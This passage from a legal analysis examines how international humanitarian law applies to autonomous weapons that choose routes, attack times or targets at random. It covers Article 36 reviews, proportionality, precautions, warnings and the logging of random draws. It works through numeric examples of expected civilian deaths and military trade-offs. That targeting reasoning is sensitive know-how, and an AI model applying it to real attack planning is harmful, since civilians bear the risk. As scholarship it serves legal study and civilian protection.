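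Scatter is a much better comparison for a missile that weaves at random toward a fixed target. The aim point stays the same, and the randomness changes only where the missile would crash if it failed on the way. Suppose it fails on 1 flight in 50 and picks one of four tracks with equal probability, and one track crosses a town. The chance of a crash somewhere along that track is 1 in 200, and planners can treat this like the outer part of a gun's scatter. Unlike a gunner, who can't remove part of the scatter, they can also delete that track and leave the enemy guessing among the other three.

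The effect of random timing depends a good deal on how long the delay can be. A delay of up to 30 seconds before a strike in an empty valley changes little, and planners can allow for it much as they allow for wind. If the software can pick any moment between 2 a.m. and noon to strike a market street, the number of people at risk may range from none to hundreds. The planners' estimate should then cover the worst permitted moment, and they should shorten the window if that moment is unacceptable.

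The precedent is weakest for random choice among targets. It still works fairly well within a single military objective, such as when the software picks which of six hangars on an isolated airfield to hit first. The hangars have much the same surroundings, and a commander who ordered an attack on the airfield has in effect accepted any of them. The precedent stops working when the software chooses between the airfield and a bridge in the middle of a town. Planners can use the bombs' accuracy to estimate how likely each attack is to miss, but not to decide whether the bridge should be among the targets the software can choose.

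## Legal review of a weapon that acts at random

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty starts when the state first studies the weapon and continues through development, purchase and adoption. The state can't field the weapon if every use would be unlawful, but can field it with conditions if only some uses would be.

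More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. The United States and Israel haven't joined, though both conduct reviews. The US government does so as policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they sign a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, argues that a duty to review also follows from every state's promise to "ensure respect" for those conventions. Buchan agrees but considers that duty narrower than the one in Article 36, since it only requires states to check a weapon against the law of war before fielding it.

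The unarmed supply vehicle probably needs no review. Buchan counts equipment as a means of warfare only if it directly affects a force's ability to attack, which excludes navigation software. If the army adds a gun, software that picks the gun's targets at random is part of a weapon system, and the state has to review it.

Officers can also randomize without software. If they routinely roll dice to time their bombardments, they have arguably adopted a new method of warfare, which Article 36 covers. According to Buchan, the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it might not review the use of dice, though it would review the same random choice if it were built into a missile.

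### The tests a reviewer applies

A reviewer first checks whether any treaty specifically bans or restricts the weapon, then turns to the general rules. For a random policy, the most important is the ban on indiscriminate attacks in Article 51(4) of the protocol. It covers three kinds of attack:

- attacks that nobody directs at a specific military objective
- attacks with a weapon or method that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective"
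- attacks with a weapon or method whose effects nobody can limit as the protocol requires.

Whether an attack is of the first kind depends on what people do at the time. The other two kinds depend largely on the weapon, so a reviewer can consider them in advance.

Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use, not by every possible misuse. For a random policy, expected use has to include every action the policy could select. If the designers gave an action one chance in a thousand, they meant the weapon to take it occasionally, and the state can't dismiss the result as misuse.

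### Whether unpredictable means unlawful

In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a draft ban on using lethal autonomous weapons when their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. It links this ban, and a separate requirement of predictability and reliability, to the existing rule on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

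Someone could turn this position into an argument against all weapons that act at random:

1. A weapon is unlawful if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as required.
2. Nobody can do either without predicting what the weapon will do.
3. Nobody can predict what a weapon with a stochastic policy will do.
4. Such a weapon is therefore unlawful.

The first premise restates Article 51(4), although many weapons fail its tests only in some surroundings. But "predict" means different things in the second and third premises. To limit a weapon's effects, people have to know what it might do and how much harm each possible action could cause, but they can't know which action a stochastic policy will draw next. If a weapon picks one of six hangars at random on an isolated airfield, the commander can't predict which one it will pick, but knows that it will hit a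 hangar on that airfield unless something goes wrong.

The law seems to require that every option the weapon might choose, however unlikely, be lawful under the conditions of use, so knowing the distribution isn't enough. No state could lawfully field a weapon that attacks an ammunition depot 99 times in 100 and a school the other time, even though its distribution is perfectly known. Martić's knowledge of how his rockets scattered was likewise no defense. The probabilities matter less, and mainly because they affect how often the weapon's errors harm someone.

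Defenders of random weapons can therefore reply that a random choice among lawful actions is unpredictable only to the enemy. The 2024 article *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* partly supports this, arguing that predictability depends on who is predicting, much as an owner can predict a dog that a stranger cannot. If the system makes its random choice early and shows it to the commander, the commander can predict its action, while the enemy knows at most the odds.

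If the system chooses at random at the last second, however, the commander can't predict the choice any better than an enemy who has learned the probabilities. The reply must then be instead that the commander has judged every option lawful and so doesn't need to know which one the system will choose. A separate question, about precautions in a particular attack, is whether a commander may leave the choice to chance when one lawful option is safer for civilians.

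A predictable weapon can also hit civilians. The 2024 article gives the example of an anti-radiation missile, which generally homes in on the strongest radio source in its search area and can't distinguish a military radar from a civilian transmitter. Where both are present, it may hit the civilian one, as its designers could have predicted. The article blames the people who fired it there.

The ICRC's worry applies better to learned policies. Buchan points out that if nobody can explain a system's excellent test record, its compliance may be luck. Some writers call systems that keep learning in service "unpredictable by design". The phrase fits the 2/7 policy even more literally, but that policy can only choose road A or road B, while a learning system may start doing something that nobody listed. If a reviewer can't establish which actions a policy can take, the third premise is true in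 the sense that matters, whether or not the policy is random.

### The reply applied to three designs

**Random route.** The reply works well for a missile that weaves at random toward a fixed target, because every draw has the same objective.

It works less well if the weapon can fire at what it meets on the way. Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle armed with a machine gun. The vehicle distinguishes fighters from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. Suppose road A is paved and road B is a rough track, and the software mistakes a civilian for a fighter in 1 of 1,000 encounters on A and 1 of 50 on B. A civilian who meets the vehicle is then 20 times as likely to be mistaken for a fighter if the random draw selects road B.

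It would be better for a reviewer to allow both roads and require the gun to be locked on road B than to confine the vehicle to paved roads, which would make its route predictable again.

**Random time within an approved window.** Here the reply holds if the attack would be lawful at every moment in the window, even if the facts have changed since approval. In an ICRC example, a civilian bus becomes a military objective while it carries soldiers, then returns to civilian use before the strike. Suppose the bus has a 10 percent chance of returning to civilian use in each hour, and the weapon strikes after one, two, three, four, five or six hours with equal probability. The bus will then be civilian in about 30 percent of strikes, compared with 10 percent if the weapon always struck after one hour.

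A radar station or a warship is much less likely to stop being a military objective during the delay. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects like these, which are military by nature. That restriction would suit random timing because it excludes most targets whose status can change within hours. For any other target, the reviewer should require a short window and a fresh check just before the weapon fires, with the attack canceled if the check fails.

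**Random choice of whether to attack a doubtful object.** The reply fails here because attacking may not be a lawful option. Suppose a weapon's sensors pick out 100 objects that might be military trucks, of which 60 are trucks and 40 are civilian buses. If it attacks them all, it hits 40 buses. If it tosses a coin for each, it attacks about 50 objects and hits about 20 buses. About 40 percent of its attacks still hit buses, because the coin adds no information about what each object is.

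Buchan contrasts a soldier who fires blindly into a wood after hearing a rustle with one who does so in enemy territory after intelligence reports of an ambush there. Only the first is likely to be making an indiscriminate attack, and tossing a coin before firing would not make the shot any less blind. A weapon's probability of attack must be zero unless the evidence is good enough to attack, in which case the weapon may hold its fire at random. The protocol also requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, with a similar presumption for objects civilians normally use, such as houses and schools.

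Designers may object that an enemy will disguise its trucks as buses if the weapon never fires at doubtful objects. They could address this by randomly choosing which doubtful objects a second sensor or a person inspects more closely. The enemy still can't rely on the disguise, and the weapon fires at a doubtful object only if the inspection confirms that it is a military target.

### What states decided in 2026

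States have discussed a rule on predictability for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). On September 4, 2026, the CCW's expert group adopted by consensus a report that sets out elements for a possible agreement. The report characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator.

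In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, and that the looser wording may extend Article 36 review to equipment that isn't itself a weapon. A separate computer that draws random firing times for a missile battery might then need review along with the missiles.

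The wording on predictability was contentious. The July draft that the ICRC commented on required a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable". Because this requirement covers selection, a strict reading could rule out choosing targets at random. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records that the chair reworded a paragraph in the final week because some delegations didn't accept its terms as agreed legal language. Another United Nations transcript records a delegation's view that a system should be predictable and explainable enough "to inform the human judgment" and keep its effects lawful. A commander who knows the possible outcomes of a random choice and their probabilities could meet that standard without knowing which outcome will occur.

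The report isn't law. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), still judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty and called on states to start at the CCW's review conference in November.

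*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal for such rules was weakened. Most states had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on the last night, the text proposed only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 the text contained neither. On November 21 the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it will be binding.

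Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. The mandate that Løvold describes sets no standard of predictability or reliability, and because the talks work by consensus, any country can block such a standard. Reviewers will therefore have to rely on Article 51(4) and the other existing rules for at least two more years.

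### What belongs in the review file

Reviewers have to understand test results, but they don't need to be engineers. Backstrom and Henderson argued in *New capabilities in warfare* (2012) that lawyers, engineers and operators should work together on reviews, because lawyers need to know how forces will use a weapon and developers need to know the law it has to meet. If the weapon follows a random policy, the lawyer has to see the options it chooses from while the engineers can still easily remove one.

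The file should start with the support, which is the set of options the software can select. If the set is small, the reviewer can assess each option. If it contains thousands of paths, the designers should supply the rule that generates them and a proof that the software can't select anything else, and the reviewer can then assess the worst path the rule allows. A state that buys the weapon abroad needs all of this from the seller, because it has to conduct its own review and can't rely on the manufacturer's opinion or another state's.

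Next, the reviewer sets a permitted range for each probability. Suppose a drone can approach its target from the east or the west, and the chance of hitting a civilian building by mistake is 1 in 10,000 from the east and 1 in 1,000 from the west. If it comes from the west two times in seven, the overall chance is about 1 in 2,800. If the state has set a limit of 1 in 2,000 (the law gives no number), the drone can come from the west up to 44 percent of the time, and the reviewer can write that figure into the approval.

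The conditions of use should name the task and the users as well as the places and the weather. The 2024 article argues that it makes little sense to call a weapon reliable in general, because a rifle that works well in a forest may jam in a desert, and a trained marine will keep it working better than a novice. Testers should therefore ask whether a weapon is reliable for a given task and user. User skill offers less reassurance when the weapon follows a random policy, because a marine can clear sand out of a rifle but can't improve the policy's random draws. Users still need training to know everything the weapon might do and when to leave it switched off.

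The people who use the weapon have to know these conditions. A 2015 paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which Buchan quotes, suggests building them into the rules of engagement or operating procedures. Buchan suggests a checklist for commanders. For a random weapon, the checklist should include the worst option the weapon might select, and commanders should leave the weapon off if that option would be unlawful at the time.

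The test evidence should cover each option separately and give its error rates under each condition of use. If an option is too rare to come up in ordinary runs, the reviewer should ask for runs in which the testers forced the system to choose it. The file should also include evidence that the random generator follows the stated probabilities.

The last item is a list of changes that require a new review. Buchan argues that a modified weapon counts as new if the change is material. Making a drone lighter to save fuel wouldn't qualify, but turning software that passively defends a network into software that attacks the enemy's would. For a random policy, the same principle might work out like this:

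| Change | New legal review? |
|---|---|
| A new option, however unlikely | Yes |
| A probability moves within its permitted range | No |
| A probability moves outside its range | Yes |
| An option is removed | Only if another probability leaves its range |
| A new random generator with the same probabilities | No, but testers should check it |
| The same policy in a new kind of place | Yes, if the approval doesn't cover it |
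| The state accepts a new treaty rule that affects the weapon | Yes |

Policies that keep learning are harder to review, because the software may adjust its probabilities every day as it observes the enemy. Australia's official guide extends legal review of autonomous weapons across their whole service life, while Buchan thinks the law requires a new review only after a material change. Setting a permitted range for each probability would narrow this disagreement. The software could adjust its probabilities freely within those ranges, but if a probability moved outside its range, the unit would have to stop using the weapon and request a review. The unit would need to log the probabilities as well as the draws, because detecting drift from the draws alone is slow.

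## Random choice of target and time under the duty of precautions

A commander can use a weapon unlawfully even if it has passed its legal review. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets the rules for individual attacks. Several of its duties push planners toward the least harmful option, so it isn't obvious that they may leave the choice of target or time to chance.

States outside the protocol have much the same problem. *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) concludes from state practice that the duty to take all feasible precautions is also customary law.

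### What Article 57 requires

The first paragraph requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) points out that "operations" is broader than "attacks" and includes troop movements before combat. The paragraph therefore arguably covers even the unarmed supply vehicle. If the army randomizes the vehicle's departures, it should exclude the half hour when children walk to school, provided that this would barely hinder the mission.

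The other duties apply only to attacks. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and if a policy can pick any of three targets, they have to do this for all three. According to Quéguiner, a commander may attack only when convinced, on all the available information, that the target is military, and someone has to update that information if time passes between the plan and the attack. A long random delay therefore creates extra work. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) rejects a single fixed threshold of certainty, which suggests that planners can't clear a list of targets just by being 90 percent sure of each.

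Planners must also choose means and methods of attack that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimize it. These methods include the timing and direction of an attack. In the Second World War, the Allies bombed factories in occupied countries on days and at hours when the workers were away. In the 1991 Gulf War, commanders advised pilots to attack bridges in towns lengthwise, in the hope that bombs released too early or too late would fall in the river and not on houses. A drone could still pick at random between the two ends of the bridge, but its designers should exclude approaches from the sides.

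Article 57 also repeats the rule of proportionality, so nobody may decide to launch an attack expected to cause excessive civilian harm. If it becomes apparent later that the harm would be excessive or the target isn't military, someone must cancel or suspend the attack. Quéguiner gives two examples from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. In one, planners began to doubt that a convoy was military, so they suspended their attacks for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. They called off the operation when they learned that some of the vehicles were civilian. In the other, a pilot noticed a church near the target after launching a weapon and steered the weapon into some woods. The duty to cancel or suspend applies at every level, so a crew that sees civilians can't carry on just because a random schedule set the attack for that moment.

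The last two duties are to warn civilians and, under Article 57(3), to choose, from several targets that offer a similar military advantage, the one whose attack is expected to cause the least danger to civilians and civilian objects. Both are particularly hard to reconcile with random choice.

### What "feasible" means

When states were signing the protocol, Britain said that "feasible" covered whatever was practicable in the circumstances, including those relevant to the success of military operations. Quéguiner, drawing on the ICRC's 1987 commentary, reports the worry that this let armies put their own interests ahead of humanitarian ones. Britain later settled on "practicable or practically possible" in light of all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military (ICRC, *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*). Belgium, Spain and Italy adopted the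 same interpretation, which also appears in the amended protocol on mines. The 1987 commentary itself mostly appeals to common sense and good faith.

A planner can therefore give military reasons, such as the need for surprise, for not taking a precaution. Those reasons can't excuse a disproportionate attack, because the prohibition on such attacks is "absolute and not subject to feasibility" (ICRC 2020). Incidental harm can be lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and didn't expect the harm to be excessive.

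### Three possible attack times

Suppose an army plans to bomb a fuel depot beside a market. Its planners expect 0.5 civilian deaths from an attack at 2 a.m., 0.6 at 5 a.m. and 4 at noon. If the army picks one of the three times at random, with equal probability, the expected number of deaths is (0.5 + 0.6 + 4)/3 = 1.7. If it picks between only the two early times in the same way, the expected number is 0.55. Suppose also that a reasonable commander would consider more than 2 expected deaths excessive for this depot, though the law sets no numerical limit.

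If the time makes no military difference, a planner who takes the figures literally is not allowed to run either lottery. The duty to minimize harm points to 2 a.m., when expected deaths are 0.5, and averaging 0.5 with larger numbers always gives more than 0.5. In practice, nobody can estimate deaths well enough to tell 0.5 from 0.6, so few people would object to a lottery over the early times. A lottery that includes noon is harder to defend, because expected deaths are clearly higher then.

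A lottery therefore needs a military reason. If there is one, the planner still has to know whether the ban on excessive harm applies to each draw or to the lottery as a whole.

### Judging each draw or the average

On the first reading, every possible draw must be lawful by itself. Noon is over the limit of 2, so the planner may run the two-time lottery but not the three-time one. On the second reading, the proportionality test applies to the expected harm of the whole lottery. The three-time lottery then passes, because its expected harm of 1.7 is below 2.

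Using the average can reasonably be defended. Article 57 concerns the harm an attack "may be expected" to cause, and when the commander starts the random selection, nobody knows which time it will produce. Britain likewise stated on ratification that commanders have to decide on the information reasonably available at the time. The outcome of every attack is uncertain anyway, since 0.5 expected deaths could mean a 1 in 20 chance of killing ten people.

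Quéguiner also offers two rough precedents. If planners decide to destroy every bridge over a river to stop an army, they may judge the operation as a whole, even if a pilot thinks the harm at one bridge is excessive. The committee that reviewed the 1999 bombing for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor wrote that precautions that worked in a very high percentage of cases aren't necessarily inadequate because they failed in a small number.

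Neither precedent offers much support. In the bridge example, the attacker means to destroy all the bridges, and destroying each one helps stop the army, whereas the times not drawn contribute nothing to an attack at noon. The committee was writing about precautions that sometimes fail, but a planner who includes noon in the lottery expects excessive harm whenever noon is drawn. Quéguiner adds that investigators must still examine the specific incident.

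The words "any attack" in the ban on excessive harm support judging each draw separately, and the duty to cancel supports it more strongly. IIHL (2021), a paper from a roundtable on the law of war, describes precautions as a continuous obligation that usually lasts until the attack and sometimes through it. Once the draw selects noon, the expected harm rises from 1.7 to 4, so whoever sees the draw has to cancel the attack. The averaging approach would therefore permit a lottery that can select an attack the crew may not carry out.

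Averaging is also easy to abuse. A planner who chose randomly between 2 a.m. and noon could give noon a probability of up to 43 percent and stay under the limit. An attack expected to kill 400 people would pass if its probability were 1 in 300 and the army otherwise attacked at 2 a.m.

The case for judging an attack by its average expected harm is strongest when the random draw comes after the last chance to intervene. If a missile carries a random timer and cannot be recalled, the commander makes only one decision, to launch, and expects an average of 1.7 deaths. Even so, the planner chose a timer that includes noon when one limited to the early hours might have sufficed, which is a failure to minimize harm. If courts accepted the average here, armies could also loosen the rules for themselves by making sure that nobody learns the result of a draw in time to intervene.

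Autonomous weapons make it harder to insist on judging each draw. ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) points out that their users don't know the specific target, or exactly when and where the attack will happen, even if nothing in the software is random. Users can't review each attack, but they can limit the weapon's task, area and hours so that every attack it could make would be lawful. I think this standard is right for a random policy too, and that the first reading is better.

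### When predictable attacks fail

The best defense of randomizing toward a more harmful option is that an enemy who knows when the attack is coming will be ready for it. Suppose an attack succeeds 90 percent of the time if it surprises the enemy and 30 percent if it doesn't, and that the enemy can be ready at only one of the three times. The enemy knows the probabilities but not the draw. If the army attacks repeatedly until it destroys the depot, and each attempt carries the same risk to civilians, the plans compare like this:

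| Plan | Expected deaths per attack | Chance of success | Expected deaths per depot destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 a.m. | 0.5 | 30% | 1.7 |
| 2 a.m. or 5 a.m. | 0.55 | 60% | 0.9 |
| All three times | 1.7 | 70% | 2.4 |

The lottery over the early times is better than the fixed plan for both the army and the civilians. It slightly raises the expected deaths per attack but halves the number of attacks the army needs. Adding noon raises the chance of success by another ten percentage points but more than doubles the deaths per depot destroyed. With these numbers, giving noon even a small probability increases the deaths per depot destroyed.

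Whether the gain counts as military advantage depends on the kind of gain. A better chance of destroying this depot in this attack surely counts, because an attack offers more advantage when it is more likely to succeed. A general reputation for unpredictability, which might make the enemy spread its defenses thinner next month, probably isn't the "concrete and direct" advantage that proportionality requires.

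The safety of the attacker's own forces is more contentious. Suppose the enemy shoots down the aircraft in one attack in 10 when it is ready and in one attack in 100 when it isn't. The expected losses per 100 attacks are 10 aircraft under the fixed plan, 5.5 with the two-time lottery and 4 with a lottery over all three times. A planner could call this reduction a military advantage. The objection is that the reduction exists only in comparison with a more dangerous attack that the army never made. If it counted, a planner could justify almost any civilian harm by describing a sufficiently dangerous alternative.

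These gains seem to fit more naturally under feasibility, which explicitly includes military considerations. Under Britain's military manual, for instance, commanders are to consider the risks that their options pose to their own troops. A planner can argue that always attacking at 2 a.m. isn't a feasible precaution, because most of the attacks would fail and more aircraft would be lost. That seems a good enough reason to accept an extra 0.05 expected deaths per attack. But it would be a poor reason to add noon to the possible attack times, since doing so would save 3 aircraft in 200 attacks and kill about 230 more civilians. If 4 expected deaths are excessive for this depot, an attack expected to cause them is prohibited regardless of which precautions are feasible.

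If the depot were important enough that 4 deaths weren't excessive, an attack at noon would be proportionate. The planner would still have to look for less harmful ways to surprise the enemy. An attack at one of ten equally likely times between midnight and 5 a.m., each with at most 0.6 expected deaths, would succeed 84 percent of the time. It would be less harmful and more likely to succeed than the three-time lottery. Decoys or a second direction of approach might also help.

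Defenders of random timing also argue that if the army never attacks at noon, the enemy can do all its refueling then, with the market as cover. This is a real disadvantage, but the law doesn't make the depot immune at noon. A commander can order a midday attack if so much fuel passes through the depot then that the military advantage would justify 4 expected deaths. Choosing the time at random doesn't help the commander determine whether that is true on a given day.

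### Random choice among targets

If the three figures belonged to three separate depots instead of three times, the stricter wording of Article 57(3) would apply. When several military objectives offer a similar advantage, "the objective to be selected shall be that" which endangers civilians least. Quéguiner gives the example of a telephone exchange in a city and transmission lines far from where people live. If cutting the lines achieves about as much as attacking the exchange, the attacker must cut them. A policy that chose between the two by coin toss would break the rule half the time.

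An army that intends to destroy all the depots and randomizes only the order of attack isn't choosing between them in this sense. But if it might stop after the first, it should start with the depot where an attack would endanger civilians least.

The defense from predictability is hard to reconcile with Article 57(3). Suppose the enemy can guard only one of the two safer depots, which have 0.5 and 0.6 expected deaths. If the army always attacks the safer of the two, the enemy guards it and the attack succeeds 30 percent of the time. If the army and the enemy both choose evenly at random, an attack on either depot succeeds 60 percent of the time. The two depots then offer a similar advantage, so Article 57(3) requires the planner to attack the safer one. But a planner who always does so becomes predictable again, and the success rate drops back to 30 percent.

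One way to resolve this is to compare plans instead of single attacks. A plan of always attacking the safer depot doesn't offer an advantage similar to the lottery's, because it works half as often. But the article refers to the attack on each objective, so a strict reader could reject this comparison. If the estimates are 0.5 and 0.6, the dispute hardly matters, because they are too rough to rank the two depots. If they are 0.5 and 4, the strict reading seems safer, because otherwise an army could excuse a great deal of harm by saying that it had to be unpredictable.

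### Filter, draw, check again

If every draw has to be lawful, the steps have to come in a certain order:

1. Planners remove every option that they can't verify as a military objective, that would cause excessive harm, or that is more harmful than the military gain can excuse.
2. They set the probabilities of the remaining options, and the system draws one.
3. A person or a reliable sensor checks the drawn option against current information.
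4. The attack goes ahead, or someone cancels it because the facts have changed.

The random draw must happen early enough for a human supervisor to check the result before the attack. According to the ICRC, a supervisor needs to understand the situation, have enough time, and have a working link or control in order to intervene. A system that draws a target and fires a second later leaves the supervisor no time to intervene. IIHL attaches the duty to people with both the authority and the practical ability to take precautions, so the officer who sees the draw should also have the power to stop the attack.

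Making the random draw early also lets the army concentrate surveillance on the selected option. But the enemy may notice drones circling only one depot, so the army may have to keep some of them over the others.

Cancellations change the probabilities. Suppose the system draws 2 a.m. or 5 a.m. with equal probability, and the final check cancels 10 percent of attacks at 2 a.m. but 40 percent at 5 a.m., when traders start to arrive. After each cancellation, it draws again for the next night. If π(*a*) is the planned probability of an option and *s*(*a*) is its chance of passing the check, the share of attacks that actually use it is

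π(*a*)*s*(*a*) / Σ π(*b*)*s*(*b*).

For 2 a.m. this is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60 percent, although the planners specified 50. They could restore an even split by drawing 2 a.m. 40 percent of the time, but the system would then more often draw the time when more civilians are around, and rely more on the check to protect them. It's probably better to accept the 60 percent and approve it openly.

An enemy can exploit this too, much as it could exploit the safety monitor that turned the supply vehicle away from crowds. If the enemy arranges for traders to arrive before 5 a.m. every day, every attack that goes ahead will be at 2 a.m. Officers can accidentally produce the same effect by cancelling draws they dislike and drawing again, so they should cancel only for reasons they write down.

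Repeated draws also weaken the protection the check gives. Suppose civilians are near a target on nine nights in ten, and the check misses them 5 percent of the time. On any one night, the chance that the army attacks with civilians present is 4.5 percent. If it tries every night until the check finds no civilians, that chance rises to 0.045/(0.045 + 0.1), or 31 percent. The planners should remove such an option before the draw, or at least limit the number of attempts.

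### Warnings and random timing

Article 57 requires "effective advance warning" of attacks that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". An attack at a random time depends on surprise, so its planner might claim this exception for every such attack. Quéguiner treats warning as the rule and allows exceptions only in special circumstances, such as when a warning would ruin the operation or seriously endanger its success. In 1999, for example, NATO had complete control of the air, so it could hardly argue that victory depended on surprise.

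A warning can come too late or too early. In Lebanon in 2006, Israeli forces reportedly gave some residents only two hours' notice. NATO warned the Yugoslav authorities on April 12, 1999, of an attack on the Serbian radio and television building in Belgrade but did not attack until April 23, by which time people no longer believed the threat.

Random timing can easily cause the second problem. Suppose 200 people leave their homes after a warning, and each day a tenth of those still away come back. If the attack comes on a random day within the next ten, an average of about 83 people will be home. If the army limits the delay to one or two days, the average is 29. A planner who wants a longer window has to repeat the warning and make sure the estimate for each possible day includes the people who have returned by then.

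The army can warn residents without revealing the hour drawn. It could tell them to stay away from the depot between midnight and 5 a.m. for the next three nights, which would tell the enemy only the window. It could also warn people away for a whole day. If nine people in ten obeyed, expected deaths would fall from 4 to 0.4 for a noon attack and from 1.7 to 0.17 for the three-time lottery. But if the warning let the enemy stay ready all day, every attack would have only a 30 percent chance of success, and randomizing the hour would achieve nothing.

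When a system chooses at random among three depots, planners have to decide whom to warn. Waiting for the draw and warning only the people near the chosen depot reveals the target to the enemy. If planners warn people near all three, two groups leave home unnecessarily and may not leave the next time. Warning all three groups is honest as long as the policy could pick any of the three depots. Also warning people near a fourth depot that the army does not intend to attack would be deceptive, and Quéguiner cites the view that warnings must never serve as a ruse.

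Civilians who stay behind keep their legal protection. During the 2006 war, Israel's justice minister reportedly said that anyone still in southern Lebanon could count as a Hezbollah supporter because civilians had been given time to leave. Quéguiner calls this legally untenable. For the depot, the planners must therefore estimate how many people will actually be there at each time the policy might pick, and remove any time when the expected harm is still excessive.

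## Recording and replaying a random decision

After a random choice ends badly, investigators need to know which option the system drew and what the others were. A computer can usually repeat the choice exactly, because a pseudorandom generator only does arithmetic, but repeating everything else the software was doing at the time is harder.

### From a seed to a road

A toy generator shows the principle. It multiplies the seed by 8, adds 3, divides by 49 and keeps the remainder as the first random number. It applies the same steps to each number to get the next. The supply vehicle takes road A if the number is below 14 and road B otherwise. The generator produces every number from 0 to 48 once before it repeats, so over a full cycle the vehicle takes road A exactly two times in seven.

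With a seed of 5, the first number is 8 × 5 + 3 = 43, so the vehicle takes B. The next calculation gives 8 × 43 + 3 = 347, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 49, so the vehicle takes A. The first six numbers are 43, 4, 35, 38, 13 and 9, and the roads are B, A, B, B, A, A. Anyone who starts from 5 gets the same six roads. An investigator who needs only the fifth trip can start from 38, the generator's state just before that trip. Real generators have far more states and scramble the numbers much better, but they are repeatable for the same reason.

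Some chips instead make random numbers from physical noise, such as heat in a circuit. These have no seed, so the vehicle has to log every value it uses. A simple compromise is to take one number from the chip before each sortie, log it, and use it as the seed of an ordinary generator.

### What the log has to contain

To repeat a decision, investigators need:

- the exact version of the software and of any trained model, with its settings and the type of processor
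- the seed, or the generator's state at some known moment
- every sensor reading, with the time the sensor took it and the time the software received it
- every operator command, with its time
- the order in which each part of the software handled these events.

The log should also contain the options the software drew from, their probabilities and the one it drew. Replay doesn't strictly need these, but without them nobody can check that a replay matches what happened. They also remain useful if replay fails. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends a similar practice called "cognitive instrumentation", which records sensor readings, the software's internal model of its surroundings and the steps leading to each decision. It warns that the volume of data may overwhelm analysts.

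### Shared generators, separate streams and counters

Programmers often use one random number generator for the whole system. Suppose the vehicle's camera software also draws from it to pick which parts of an image to examine, and a cloud of dust makes the software draw one extra number after the first trip. That draw uses up the 4, which would have chosen the road for the second trip. The roads are now B, B, B, A, A, B, so the extra draw has changed three of the next five trips.

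A perfect replay would include the dusty image and the extra random number drawn because of it. But when modules share one stream of random numbers, a missing or additional draw shifts all the numbers that follow. If the log is missing one dusty image, or an engineer adds a diagnostic that draws a random number, every later road choice in the replay may be wrong. As with software updates, the remedy is to give each module its own stream, in this case with its own seed.

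Separate streams still have to run in order. If part of the log is missing and nobody knows how many numbers the route software drew in the gap, the investigators have lost their place. Salmon, Moraes and colleagues (2011), in *Parallel Random Numbers*, described generators that avoid this by computing the *n*th number directly:

*x* = *b*(key, *n*)

Here *b* is a scrambling function borrowed from cryptography or modeled on it, the key selects the stream, and *n* is a counter. The documentation for JuliaRandom, a collection of software for the Julia programming language, gives output from one of these generators, Philox. Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the first value is about 0.003 at counter 0 and about 0.338 at counter 123. The program can jump to counter 123 without working through the counters in between. When the user sets the counter back to 0, the generator produces the first value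 again.

If the counter is the trip number and the vehicle takes route A whenever the generated value is below 2/7 (about 0.286), it takes route A on trip 0 and route B on trip 123. An investigator with the key can check the choice on trip 123 even if the logs of all earlier trips are lost.

Salmon and colleagues suggest using an object's identity as the key and the time as the counter. For a fleet, the key could combine a seed with the vehicle's number and the type of decision. Each pair of key and counter must be used only once. If a power failure resets the trip number to 0, the vehicle will repeat its old sequence of roads, so it should save each new trip number before drawing any random numbers. Numbering the draws also exposes missing ones, and any gap in the log, such as a jump from draw 41 to draw 43, should be explained.

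Some fast generators cannot keep their sequences secret from an enemy. Random123, a library by Salmon and Moraes, comes with a warning that its generators are unsuitable for security.

### Thread timing

*Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) lists randomized path planning among the algorithms that are inherently nondeterministic and hard to test. But the planner's random numbers are the easiest part to repeat if the seed is logged. Much of the difficulty comes from incidental nondeterminism, which is variation that nobody designed into the system.

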